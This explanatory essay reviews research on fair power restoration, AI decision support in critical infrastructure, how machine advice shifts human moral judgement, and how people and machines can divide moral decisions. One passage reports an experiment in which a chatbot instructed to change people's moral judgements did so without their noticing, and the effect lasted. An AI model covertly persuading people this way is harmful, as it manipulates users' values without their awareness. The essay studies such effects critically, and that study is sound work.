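After a storm, utilities have to decide which power lines to repair first. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision on a standard test grid with 33 connection points. Six broken lines split the grid into seven areas, and ten repair workers have 24 hours to make repairs.

The cheapest plan leaves one area dark for 17 hours because the area uses little power and has no generators. Another plan does the most for the worst-served area. It repairs that area's line earlier, which shortens the blackout to 10 hours, but the grid delivers 5.8% less power overall and the total cost rises by 52%. Most of the added cost comes from the undelivered power, which the model prices at $2,000 per megawatt-hour, compared with $73 for generation.

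A smaller improvement for the worst-served place costs much less. That place gets the equivalent of 7 hours of full supply out of 24 under the cheapest plan and 14 under the fairest. When Mao and colleagues limited the extra cost to 25%, the software found a plan that gives it 10 hours, costs 8.6% more and delivers only 1% less power. Raising the limit to 50% brought no further gain. The first three extra hours take about a fifth as much power from everyone else as the last four.

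The researchers then gave each place a vulnerability score from 1 to 5, multiplied its lost supply by that score and minimised the highest result. With no other protection, the worst-served place dropped to about 9 hours of supply. A second version guaranteed every place at least three quarters of the supply it would get under a plan that ignores vulnerability, which brought the minimum back up to 14 hours at almost no extra cost.

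Some of the gains for vulnerable places came without any change to the repairs. During the evening shortage, one place with a score of 5 kept its full supply, while two places with a score of 1 on the same stretch of grid took more of the cuts. Multiplying by the score assumes that an hour without power is five times as bad in a place with a score of 5 as in one with a score of 1. An index that ranks places by vulnerability doesn't establish such a ratio, and the scores in this study were random numbers. The study shows how the method works, but not what a real city would give up for fairness. It also assumes that the operator knows all the damage from the start.

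### How power cuts differ from triage

A doctor with one free bed knows which two patients are competing for it, whereas the harm from a power cut is statistical and falls on groups. The 0.97% that Indigenous Texans lose in the Texas model is equivalent to about 70 minutes without power over five days, but this is an average: most people would lose no power, and a few might lose it for days. If an outage in a heatwave raises the number of deaths, it may be impossible to tell which of the people who died would otherwise have lived.

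A group can be vulnerable because it loses more power or because it suffers more from the same loss, and one can occur without the other. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs* notes that shutoffs have been documented to harm low-income households and medically vulnerable people disproportionately. In the Texas model, however, low-income residents lost less power than average (0.92% against 1.22% with no lines buried). A rule that only equalises lost power would give them no extra protection, even though a poor family may find it harder to replace a fridge full of food.

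Power cuts also happen repeatedly. PG&E (2026) reported another shutoff in May 2026. Repetition allows a kind of fairness that triage doesn't, because a town that lost power last week can be spared this week, while a patient who dies without a ventilator can't have a turn later. Kody and colleagues' limit on losses over a whole season makes use of this. But if the same town loses power in every storm because it is the easiest to cut off, small disadvantages add up over the years, even though no single decision looks unfair.

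Finally, the people affected are absent when the operator decides, both those who would lose power and those whose homes would burn if the line stayed on. A patient's family can argue with the doctor, but the operator sees only demand at points on a grid. Customers get a warning, and the public gets an explanation afterwards. Southern California Edison's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for October 28, 2025 De-Energization Event* (2025) reached the state regulator 17 days after the shutoff. Towns can influence who loses power only if utilities consult them about the rules before the fire season.

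### Railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the EU and Switzerland, develops AI for control rooms in power grids, railways and air traffic control. The project's paper *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) found that decisions in the three fields have much in common, with rail and air traffic the most alike. Operators in all three balance conflicting objectives under time pressure, although the consequences differ.

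When a train is delayed or a track is blocked, railway dispatchers must decide which trains wait. In an invented example, an express with 400 passengers and a local train with 60 need the same stretch of single track, and the dispatcher can hold the express for 3 minutes or the local train for 10. Holding the express causes 1,200 passenger-minutes of delay and holding the local train causes 600. Minimising total delay therefore means holding the local train, but protecting the worst-hit passengers means holding the express, because nobody then waits more than 3 minutes. Counting minutes may also leave out the real harm, since a ten-minute delay could make the local train's passengers miss the last bus home and strand them overnight.

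Rail dispatchers already have decision-support software. The Swiss Federal Railways' system, for example, monitors traffic and offers alternative routes. At a demonstration in Sweden in May 2026, developers showed AI that detects conflicts between trains (Europe's Rail, *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event*, 2026).

In air traffic control, the main limit on capacity is how many aircraft a controller can monitor safely. Accepting more flights reduces delays but increases the controller's workload, and a mistake would endanger everyone on board. Planners can move flights or reassign controllers up to seven days ahead, which leaves them time to review what the software recommends. AI4REALNET is also developing software that redraws the boundaries between controllers' sectors and lets people guide the result, according to CORDIS's *Periodic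 Reporting for period 2*.

### What operators' tools show them

GridOptions is one of the first AI decision-support tools in the control room of a high-voltage grid. It suggests ways to prevent overloaded lines during the next 24 hours. It shows operators several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject, and they remain in full control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that it compares plans on grid security and on how complicated they are to carry out, so an operator can see when one plan is safer but needs more switching. These two criteria don't cover which customers would lose power if a plan failed. The tool also still needs a way to show how uncertain its results are.

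AI4REALNET's interface gives operators a live view of the network, a timeline of events, risk notices, and AI suggestions they can adopt. In *AINETUS*, the project's coordinator stresses that people remain accountable (Bessa, 2026). The project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. CORDIS lists qualities such as reliability, efficiency, workload and trust, but not how fairly outages or delays are shared.

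The project's 2026 grid challenge shows how a narrower measure can reward a tactic that could leave a real grid more vulnerable. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller that completed 189 of 208 test scenarios, partly by switching off some lines in advance. The challenge's rules cancelled a simulated attack on a region if any line open to attack there was already off. A real attacker could choose another line, and the grid would have less spare capacity to cope.

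*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) proposes leaving ethical trade-offs to people by keeping them in command in strategic or unexpected situations, where routine procedures are not enough. But many trade-offs arise in routine operation, whenever software minimises a total. They can also arise in schemes that switch nobody off. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "demand response" programmes, in which customers adjust when they use electricity. These can favour richer households if poorer ones can't afford smart meters. The paper also notes that most power-system AI can count as high-risk under EU law.

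Operators can't weigh a trade-off that their screens don't show. Mao and colleagues recommend that operators look at how long each place goes without power as well as at the total cost. For plans A and B, the screens would show the totals of 60 and 80, and also that plan A's loss falls entirely on one town while plan B's is 20 in each of four towns.

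## How machine advice changes a person's moral judgement

Hospitals and power companies usually leave the final decision to a person. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, give the usual reasons, above all that only people can weigh moral considerations and take responsibility for the result. But the person's judgement can still depend on the software. Suppose a doctor has one intensive-care bed left and would give it to either an older or a younger patient, whichever the software recommended. Whoever set the software's weights has then determined who gets the bed, even though the doctor made the final decision.

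Machine advice can change a person's moral judgement through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two resulting kinds of mistake: errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they act on bad advice. A nurse makes the first kind by overlooking a patient the software did not flag, and the second by sending home a patient the software wrongly rated as stable. People can also show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

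These ideas are easiest to test when there is a right answer. For a moral trade-off, researchers can only compare what people choose after the advice with what they chose before it, or with what similar people choose after different advice or none. A change isn't necessarily bad, since a colleague's good argument can also change a doctor's mind. A change is more worrying if the doctor doesn't notice it, or if the opposite advice would have swayed the doctor just as much.

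### Following wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias on a task with right answers. They asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets answered, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

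In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for AI knowledge, practice scores and other factors. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Military training may explain these differences, but the cadets also took the survey three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common.

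Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The researchers count people as following advice only if they switch to it, and judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included cases where the AI agreed with a person's first answer and no switch was possible.

### A choice between soldiers and civilians

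The field study *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) used a task that, unlike identifying aircraft, involves a moral trade-off. As part of a military strategy course, 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months. The researchers randomly assigned 41 to a humanoid robot and 21 to a person. Both advisers gave the same help with gathering intelligence, checking targets and assessing threats. Each cadet then chose who would die in an imaginary war.

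| Option | Who dies | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, some civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, some soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

The researchers adapted this scale from a war dilemma by Guzmán and colleagues (2022), who treat moral judgements as graded trade-offs and found that people rarely choose the extremes. A yes-or-no question would miss a cadet's move from option 2 to option 3. However, only the steps from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5 save lives overall. Moving from 1 to 2, or from 3 to 4, changes who dies but leaves the total about the same.

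Each cadet chose three times. Before any advice, 61% picked one of the three compromises, and the median choice was option 2. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths (option 5) before the second choice and minimising civilian deaths (option 1) before the third.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer. The rate was nearly the same with the robot adviser (20 of 41) as with the human one (10 of 21). The median answer rose from 2 to 3. Some cadets followed the advice only partly, including one who took "the next best option" because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 cadets (93%) changed their answer again, and 16 (53%) returned to their original answer.

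The researchers call this a "moral rebound", in which people first comply and then reassert their own values. They say the other 14 cadets made a lasting change by combining the advice with their own beliefs. But the published counts show that hardly any of the 14 kept the change they made after the first recommendation. The second recommendation moved 34 cadets, all towards fewer civilian deaths, including six who had not moved before. By the end, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less so. Six of the 19 were those who had not moved before, and the other 13 were from the group of 14. These 13 had gone back past their starting point in the direction of the latest advice.

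Every cadet heard the recommendations in the same order, so the study can't show whether they returned to their own values or followed whichever advice came last. Both explanations predict the same answers, because the second recommendation pointed back towards where most cadets had started. If half the cadets had heard the civilian-protection advice first, those in that group would have finished near option 2 if they were returning to their own values, or nearer option 5 if they were following the latest advice.

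The study also had no group that answered three times without advice. Some people change their answer when asked the same question again, as in the kidney studies. But random changes would go in both directions, and these overwhelmingly followed the advice. The cadets may also have guessed what the researchers expected.

The robot and human advisers may have differed in influence more than the percentages show, because a real difference of 20 percentage points could go undetected in groups this small. Both groups also received the recommendations as text, so when deciding, they read the same words attributed to different advisers. One cadet with a human adviser could not remember who the adviser was.

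The cadets' reasons changed along with their choices. In the robot group, the share citing total deaths fell from 49% after the first recommendation to 22% after the second, while the share citing the protection of civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Few cadets in either group said they were just following the adviser. The researchers conclude that the cadets did not obey blindly and that the advice changed how they weighed the considerations. That may be right, but people can also find reasons for a choice after making it.

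### Relying on an adviser whose morals people doubt

Some cadets doubted the robot's moral competence, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The robot group still changed its answers as often as the human-advised group. *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap between trust and behaviour in an earlier experiment, in which 428 people recruited online played drone operators. Some delivered gas masks to one of three places after a chemical accident, and others chose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone.

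In one example, the options were an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92. The first is the most likely to succeed, but it would save 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the others. Participants had 30 seconds to decide. Each worked with both a human expert and an AI, whose advice favoured the option most likely to succeed half the time and the option with the highest average number of people saved the other half.

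Although participants rated the AI as less morally trustworthy than the human expert, they also rated it as more capable, and they did not rely on it less. They relied on the two about equally at first, but by the fourth decision with each, they departed from the AI's suggestion 38% of the time and from the human's 43%. It made no significant difference whether the expert only gave advice or made the choice itself, subject to the participant's veto. Participants did not choose before seeing the advice, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have picked the same option anyway.

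### Time pressure and felt responsibility

People might rely more on advice when they have little time. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Playing drone operators, they decided whether to attack a group of enemies. Some scenarios had a clear answer. Others posed a moral dilemma, in which attacking threatened civilians or infrastructure but holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and did so both with and without an AI recommendation.

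Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified an attack, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the moral scenarios. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI or the time limit on these rates. But participants felt slightly less responsible when they had the AI's help (69 versus 75, on a scale from −100 to 100) and when they had 4 seconds instead of 15 (71 versus 73). In the moral scenarios, the shorter limit lowered the responsibility rating from 74 to 70.

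The researchers think that time pressure may have led people to rely too much on the AI, but their analysis doesn't show this because it compares how often people attacked, not how often they followed the advice. If the AI recommended attacking in some moral scenarios and holding back in others, its effects could cancel out in the overall attack rate. The evidence that people felt less responsible is stronger, but the effect is small, and participants saw how each decision turned out before they rated their responsibility.

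### How long a change lasts

The cadet study doesn't show what happens when nobody contradicts the first advice. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, participants discussed the same dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o, randomly assigned to argue from either duties or outcomes, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

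The researchers estimated duty-based and outcome-based leanings separately, so a person could gain in one without losing in the other. People who talked to the duty-based model became more duty-based but no less outcome-based, and the reverse was true for those who talked to the outcome-based model. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in duty-based leaning and 0.98 in outcome-based leaning. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. This study also had no group without advice, but repeated questioning can't explain why two randomly assigned groups moved apart.

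*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement and four with a neutral control chatbot. Only the persuasive chatbot changed their ratings, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants did not notice that it was trying to persuade them, and found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

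These results are compatible with the cadets' quick return if people tend to keep a new view until someone argues against it. The amount of discussion may also matter, since Lyu's participants each had about 50 exchanges with the model, while the cadets read two short recommendations. It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the adviser being a machine. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants reversed a moral judgement after reading counterarguments from a language model, but no group read counterarguments written by people.

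Changes in judgement may not carry over to behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people faced a real decision about helping others. They discussed it in a live chat with an AI or another participant, or received no advice. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed what they did. This may be because advisers in an open conversation often agree with the person asking, whereas the chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for a set position. It may also be easier to change what people say about a dilemma than what they do when the result is real.

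### Information with and without a recommendation

Software could instead present the relevant facts without a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 35 doctors and other medical staff from six US health systems. Each worked through 12 simulated emergencies under time pressure and decided whether the injured patient needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or both. Three cases had no AI support, and three had a display that collected the patient's vital signs and examination findings. The other six had the same display plus a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations each participant saw were deliberately wrong.

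With information and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without support. Someone who is right 55% of the time unaided would then be right 69% of the time. With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between information alone and information with a recommendation was not significant either, so these results don't show that recommendations work and information doesn't.

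The recommendations may not have caused most of the improvement. They appeared only at the end of each case, and in a third of decisions the participant had already moved on. Final answers given before that point were correct 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% in cases with information alone, although the displays were identical until then. A few people corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation, which explains some of this gap but probably not all of it. Participants' accuracy also did not differ significantly between cases with correct and incorrect recommendations.

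The researchers scored these decisions against a correct answer, so the results may not carry over to moral trade-offs. One surgeon objected that many such decisions are "based on values and not data". A surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency, assuming that its developers had trained it to the best standard. Providing only information isn't neutral in a moral choice either, since someone has to choose which facts to display.

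### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

A person can agree with an adviser's recommendation but not its reasons, or the other way round. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied the two separately. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who puts family first, the replies could be:

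- Keep the family time, because being there is how you care for your children.
- Keep the family time, because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the money will help you care for your children.

Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite choice. They picked the one that matched both their values and their choice in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only their choice in 29%.

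Perhaps people like to hear the other side argued in terms they care about, but Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred choice from the questionnaire and did not ask what they would do. Someone who puts family first might still want the promotion, in which case the adviser meant to oppose them agreed with them.

The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants. They refused all three advisers 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. Military medics in the DARPA research preferred systems that decide as they do, but those trials did not separate agreement on decisions from agreement on reasons. Park and colleagues did not test whether any adviser changed people's minds. An adviser that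 starts from a person's own values might be especially persuasive, which would be useful for a second opinion but dangerous if the system had a hidden bias.

### Three ways to present moral advice

A system can recommend one option, show the opposing considerations together, or ask for the person's view before giving advice. Researchers have mostly tested single recommendations, which can change moral judgements, at least in hypothetical cases.

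The cadet study proposes showing competing values together and prompting people to reflect before they decide. For the war dilemma, a screen could show that option 5 causes the fewest deaths, all of them civilian, while option 1 spares every civilian but causes 2 million more deaths. The study did not test this, since its cadets saw the two recommendations one after the other. For urgent decisions, Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest a shorter message that states the value behind the advice, for example that an option saves the most people on average. They drew this proposal from their experiment but did not test it either. Park's participants did see conflicting advice side by side, but only to choose between advisers. A drone operator with 4 seconds would not have time to read a balanced display.

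Studies that ask for the person's view before showing the AI's advice have mainly used factual questions. In the research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, people who must first decide provisionally can become less likely to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong. They also find such systems less useful. In Söffker and Shyshova's experiment on recognising objects in road traffic, going first did not protect people's answers from bad advice. The final answers were wrong 20% of the time when the AI marked the objects first and a person checked them, and 32% of the time when the person went first. Over half of the errors in the person-first condition followed a correction by the AI. One summary in the paper swaps the two labels, but the detailed counts agree with the figures given here.

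All the cadets had recorded an answer before the first recommendation, but this did not keep them from changing their minds. Asking first does leave a record of what people thought without help. A hospital that kept such records could check how often its software changes doctors' decisions, and whether the changes consistently favour the same kind of patient.

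## Dividing moral decisions between people and machines

When a machine only gives advice, a person still has to make every decision and may not have time for them all. Letting the machine decide some cases saves time, but someone then has to choose which ones, and people still need to control the outcome.

### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be held responsible for a war crime if a machine had chosen the target. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely, and van der Waa and colleagues summarise their definition as two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to people's moral reasons, however many steps separate those people from the system's effects. The tracing condition requires at least one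 person who designed the system or works with it to have a proper moral understanding of what it does.

Suppose a hospital's software decides to send a patient home because the wards are full, as the doctor on duty would have done. If a bed comes free before the patient leaves and the software doesn't reconsider, it fails the tracking condition, because the doctor's reason for sending the patient home no longer applies. If the software also favours younger patients without the hospital or developer knowing, it fails the tracing condition. A system can meet one condition without the other. For example, a doctor might understand a crude program perfectly but be unable to make it respond to what matters.

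Verhagen and colleagues mention the objection that tracking doesn't clearly separate the reasons people act on from the reasons they ought to act on. For example, a tired doctor may want to clear the waiting room quickly, but software that responded to this motive would hardly be under better control. Some philosophers therefore think that tracing alone should determine who is responsible.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action, since people can also exercise control in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues would let military machines carry out moral decisions that people have already made, but not make any themselves. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision, because the crew chooses the target before launching it. An unmanned ship with orders to neutralise any vessel it classifies as a threat is harder to classify, because it has to interpret the order. Van Diggelen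 and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between carrying out a moral decision and making one. The same problem arises in a hospital whenever software has to handle a patient whose case isn't covered by its instructions.

### Three team design patterns

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide tasks, authority and supervision. Van der Waa and colleagues compare three patterns for moral decisions.

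| Pattern | Who decides | What the machine must be able to do | Expected weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The person decides every case | Learn how people decide, and explain its advice | Advice can bias the person and saves little work |
| The two divide the cases | The machine takes routine cases and passes on morally sensitive ones, and the person can change this allocation | Recognise a moral trade-off | Checking the allocation takes time |
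| The machine decides on prior instructions | The machine decides every case, and the person watches and can correct the instructions for next time | Resolve a moral trade-off as the person would | The person can't follow every decision |

Dividing cases between people and machines requires less of the machine than full autonomy does. If two patients need the last bed, the machine only has to detect the conflict and refer the decision to a doctor, without choosing who should get the bed.

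The patterns have a forerunner in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020), which looks at surgical robots and surveillance drones. In one example, a surgeon interrupts a robot to fix a complication. The robot warns that the repair could reduce the patient's quality of life, against the patient's stated wishes, so the surgeon doesn't act on instinct. Van der Waa and colleagues thought full moral autonomy was impossible with the technology of 2020, and warned that it might also be impossible to learn people's values accurately enough. AI is far more capable now, but that doesn't help much if people can't say what they value.

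In a first trial, van der Waa and colleagues had seven health professionals use the three patterns in the pandemic triage simulation, then interviewed them. Five ranked the advisory machine first, mainly because they kept complete control. Yet many changed their decision when the advice differed from it. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", although the advice was based on answers from ten non-experts.

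When the seven participants divided the cases with the machine, most found it hard to keep an overview. Every bed the machine filled was one they could no longer use for their own patients, so they felt they had to watch its patients too. When the machine decided everything, they felt little responsibility for the results, even though it followed values they had given it beforehand. Two participants rarely read its explanations because patients arrived so fast. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients", one said. The other five read the explanations and found them useful for understanding the machine's reasoning.

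### The pandemic triage experiment

Van den Bosch and colleagues then tested the patterns with 21 people who had no medical background. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds. Participants triaged 16 patients alone, then 16 more under each pattern, in random order. They had only three intensive-care beds each time.

After the solo round, participants said whether a patient's age, gender, family situation and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and in which direction. The researchers built the answers into a personal machine for each participant, which scored patients as follows:

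triage score = severity + (fitness + age + profession + gender + family situation) / 5

Severity runs from 1 to 3, and each of the other terms runs from −1 to 1. A patient who scores at least 3 goes to intensive care, one who scores at least 2 but less than 3 goes to the ward, and the rest go home. Suppose a participant favours older patients, women, married people and care workers. A single male librarian of 28 with moderate symptoms and low fitness scores 2 − 4/5 = 1.2, so the machine sends him home. A married nurse of 62 with the same symptoms and fitness scores 2 + 3/5 = 2.6 and gets a ward bed.

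When the machine decided alone, it applied this rule to everyone. When it shared the work, it passed patients to the participant if the patients' scores were within half a point of each other. It also alerted the participant when it had to give a patient less care than their score indicated because beds were full.

Across all four rounds, 54% of decisions met the guidelines. Decisions met them most often when the cases were divided, followed by when participants received advice. Participants working alone met them least often, and the machine alone did not do significantly better. More patients survived with advice or divided cases than with the machine alone. Based on the statistical tests, survival also seemed to be higher with advice than with divided cases, so the best pattern may depend on whether a hospital judges decisions by guideline compliance or patient survival.

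Each pattern had its own set of 16 patients, so differences between the patients may explain some of the difference between patterns. The solo round also always came first, so participants may have done better in later rounds because of practice.

The 54% looks low partly because of how the researchers measured it. An experienced ambulance nurse judged which kinds of care met the guidelines for each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A participant who had run out of beds therefore broke the guidelines whatever they decided.

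Some violations may have been deliberate attempts to keep a bed free for a later patient. Suppose one intensive-care bed is left when a severely ill but fairly fit patient arrives, and a weaker patient with equally severe symptoms comes an hour later. The guidelines prescribe intensive care for both. If the fit patient takes the bed, the weaker one has to go to the ward and may die there. If the participant sends the fit patient to the ward and keeps the bed for the weaker one, both may live. Each choice counts as one violation because one patient gets less care than prescribed, even though the second choice may save an extra life.

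Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that looking ahead like this raised the group's overall compliance as well as survival, though it would not raise compliance in this example. The data can't confirm that participants looked ahead. If they did, it would help explain why the machine did worse alone, since its rule gives a bed to whoever qualifies on arrival, regardless of who might come later.

### What participants felt, and what they valued

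Participants reported the lowest moral load (the effort and discomfort of making moral choices) in the round where the machine decided alone. A lower load could help exhausted doctors. But participants also liked that round least and found it least believable, and several said they felt less involved, so their load may have been low because they had stopped engaging with the choices.

Their ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between rounds, even though they could not intervene when the machine decided alone. This may be because the questionnaire asked about time pressure, keeping an overview and whether the care was well distributed, and a person can be happy with how a machine distributes care without having any control over it. The health professionals, who could explain themselves in interviews, clearly felt less control over the autonomous machine.

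The values participants stated before using the machines did not predict their choices. The researchers scored each decision +1 if it matched the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated, and the averages were close to zero in every round. The researchers suspect that a few direct questions did not make people think deeply enough about what they valued.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the average was also close to zero (−0.14) when the machine decided alone, even though its formula included the stated values. If the measure could not detect values that researchers had programmed in, it would probably have missed them in people too. Symptoms and full beds may have determined most of the decisions.

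### Rating how much is morally at stake

To divide cases, a machine needs some way to tell which ones are morally sensitive. In the firefighting experiment, Verhagen and colleagues gave their robots a formula for each of four kinds of decision. Rotterdam firefighters first named the features they considered most important. Then 54 people rated the moral sensitivity of invented situations on a seven-point scale, and the researchers fitted the formulas to their answers. For sending a firefighter in to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula is:

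moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes until collapse − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety limit) − 0.48 (if the victim is near the source of the fire)

With 40 minutes to collapse, a high temperature and a distant fire, neither of the last two terms applies:

6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47

The experiment used two robots that differed only in their threshold for handing a decision to the person. The cautious robot, with a threshold of 3.5, hands this rescue over, while the autonomous robot, with a threshold of 5.0, decides for itself whether to send a firefighter into the building. The researchers also asked the 54 people how comfortable they would be with a machine deciding, and average comfort turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. The autonomous robot therefore keeps a decision that the average person would not want it to make. If the other conditions stay the same, the cautious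 robot hands over any rescue with less than 59 minutes left, and the autonomous robot hands over only those with less than 29.

The ratings reflect people's opinions rather than the level of danger. A victim near the fire lowers the score by 0.48, perhaps because people found that choice more clear-cut. In the formula for sending firefighters to look for the source of the fire, one known victim adds 3.76 points, while several victims add only 3.26. This difference has no obvious moral reason and may be noise in the survey.

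### The firefighting experiment

The 72 participants, recruited from a university and the researchers' personal contacts, worked with both robots. The cautious robot left 71% of decisions to participants and the autonomous one 19%, but only 38 participants (53%) noticed this difference. Of those 38, 22 preferred the cautious robot, 11 preferred the autonomous one and 5 had no preference.

Participants placed more moral trust in the cautious robot, rating it 5.8 out of 7 on average for qualities such as being ethical and sincere, compared with 5.4 for the autonomous one. Their trust in the robots' competence did not differ significantly. They also agreed more with how the cautious robot allocated decisions. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to giving the robot more autonomy. The average results support this, although nearly half the participants did not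 notice how much more one robot involved them than the other.

The researchers also measured meaningful human control by scoring participants on how much control they felt, how well they knew the situation, how well they understood the robot, whether they intervened at the right times, and how responsible they felt. They used the lowest of the five scores as the final score, on the principle that control is only as strong as its weakest part. Participants averaged 51% with the cautious robot and 47% with the autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference.

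Some of this difference follows from the scoring. A participant who never intervened would get full marks for intervention with the cautious robot, but with the autonomous robot would lose marks for failing to take back each decision rated between 4.2 and 5.0. Participants took back only 27% of those decisions. Counting these misses against the autonomous robot is fair because it relies on people to correct it, but the size of the penalty depends on where the researchers set the thresholds.

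Participants also saw one of three types of explanation for the robots' allocations. The first group saw only the situation, the options and the sensitivity score. The second also saw how much each feature had contributed to the score, and the third instead saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw consequences overruled the robots more often, mainly to take decisions themselves. With the autonomous robot, only this group did so more as the stakes rose. One participant explained that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions".

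Explaining consequences had no significant effect on trust or on the overall control score, but it still looks useful because it prompted people to step in where the researchers thought they should. The explanations were visual, which health professionals in the earlier triage study had asked for after finding the text too slow to read. However, the researchers wrote the consequences by hand, knowing what could happen in the game. A robot in a real fire would have to predict them and might leave out the most important one.

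### When to delegate to an imperfect system

People's preferences about delegating a decision don't determine whether they should. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats delegation as a choice made under uncertainty about how accurate the system is, what values it has, and which problems and options it can access.

If a person and a system share the same values, letting the system decide any problem whatsoever is rational only if, for every quantity X and every number t:

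expected value of X, given that the system's estimate of X is at least t, is itself at least t

For example, a doctor who learns that the software estimates a patient will live at least ten more years must then expect this too. The same must hold for every other estimate the software could make. If the system's values might differ from the person's, the requirement is stricter. The person must agree with the system's preferences between options after learning its exact beliefs and values.

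Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify. The paper's example is a bet on rain. The person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. The system will forecast either 60% or 40%, but the person knows these forecasts are underconfident, because it always rains after a forecast of 60% and never after one of 40%. Suppose a ticket that pays £1 if it rains costs 55p. The person alone would refuse it, while the system would buy it only after forecasting 60%, and would always win. At 90p the system would always refuse and so miss some certain wins, but the person alone would have refused too. Delegating is never worse than deciding alone, whatever the price, even though the person would disagree with some of the system's choices after seeing its forecast.

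More generally, if the person and the system would face the same problems, the person should delegate when they expect the system's mistakes to do less harm overall than their own. The person's values determine what counts as a mistake. A misaligned system can meet this condition if it is accurate enough.

Delegating to an agent with more options can also be worthwhile when its interests differ from yours. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and decide whether to open boxes that may contain gains or losses. Alice can open three boxes and makes 0.67 on average. Bob can open the same three and two better ones, and averages 1.9. Alice could pay Bob a fee to open boxes for her and still come out ahead, although their interests conflict over the fee. Similarly, a drone that can reach casualties medics can't may be worth using even if it ranks them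 imperfectly. But more options also allow worse mistakes, as when a robot can send firefighters into a building rather than only put out fires.

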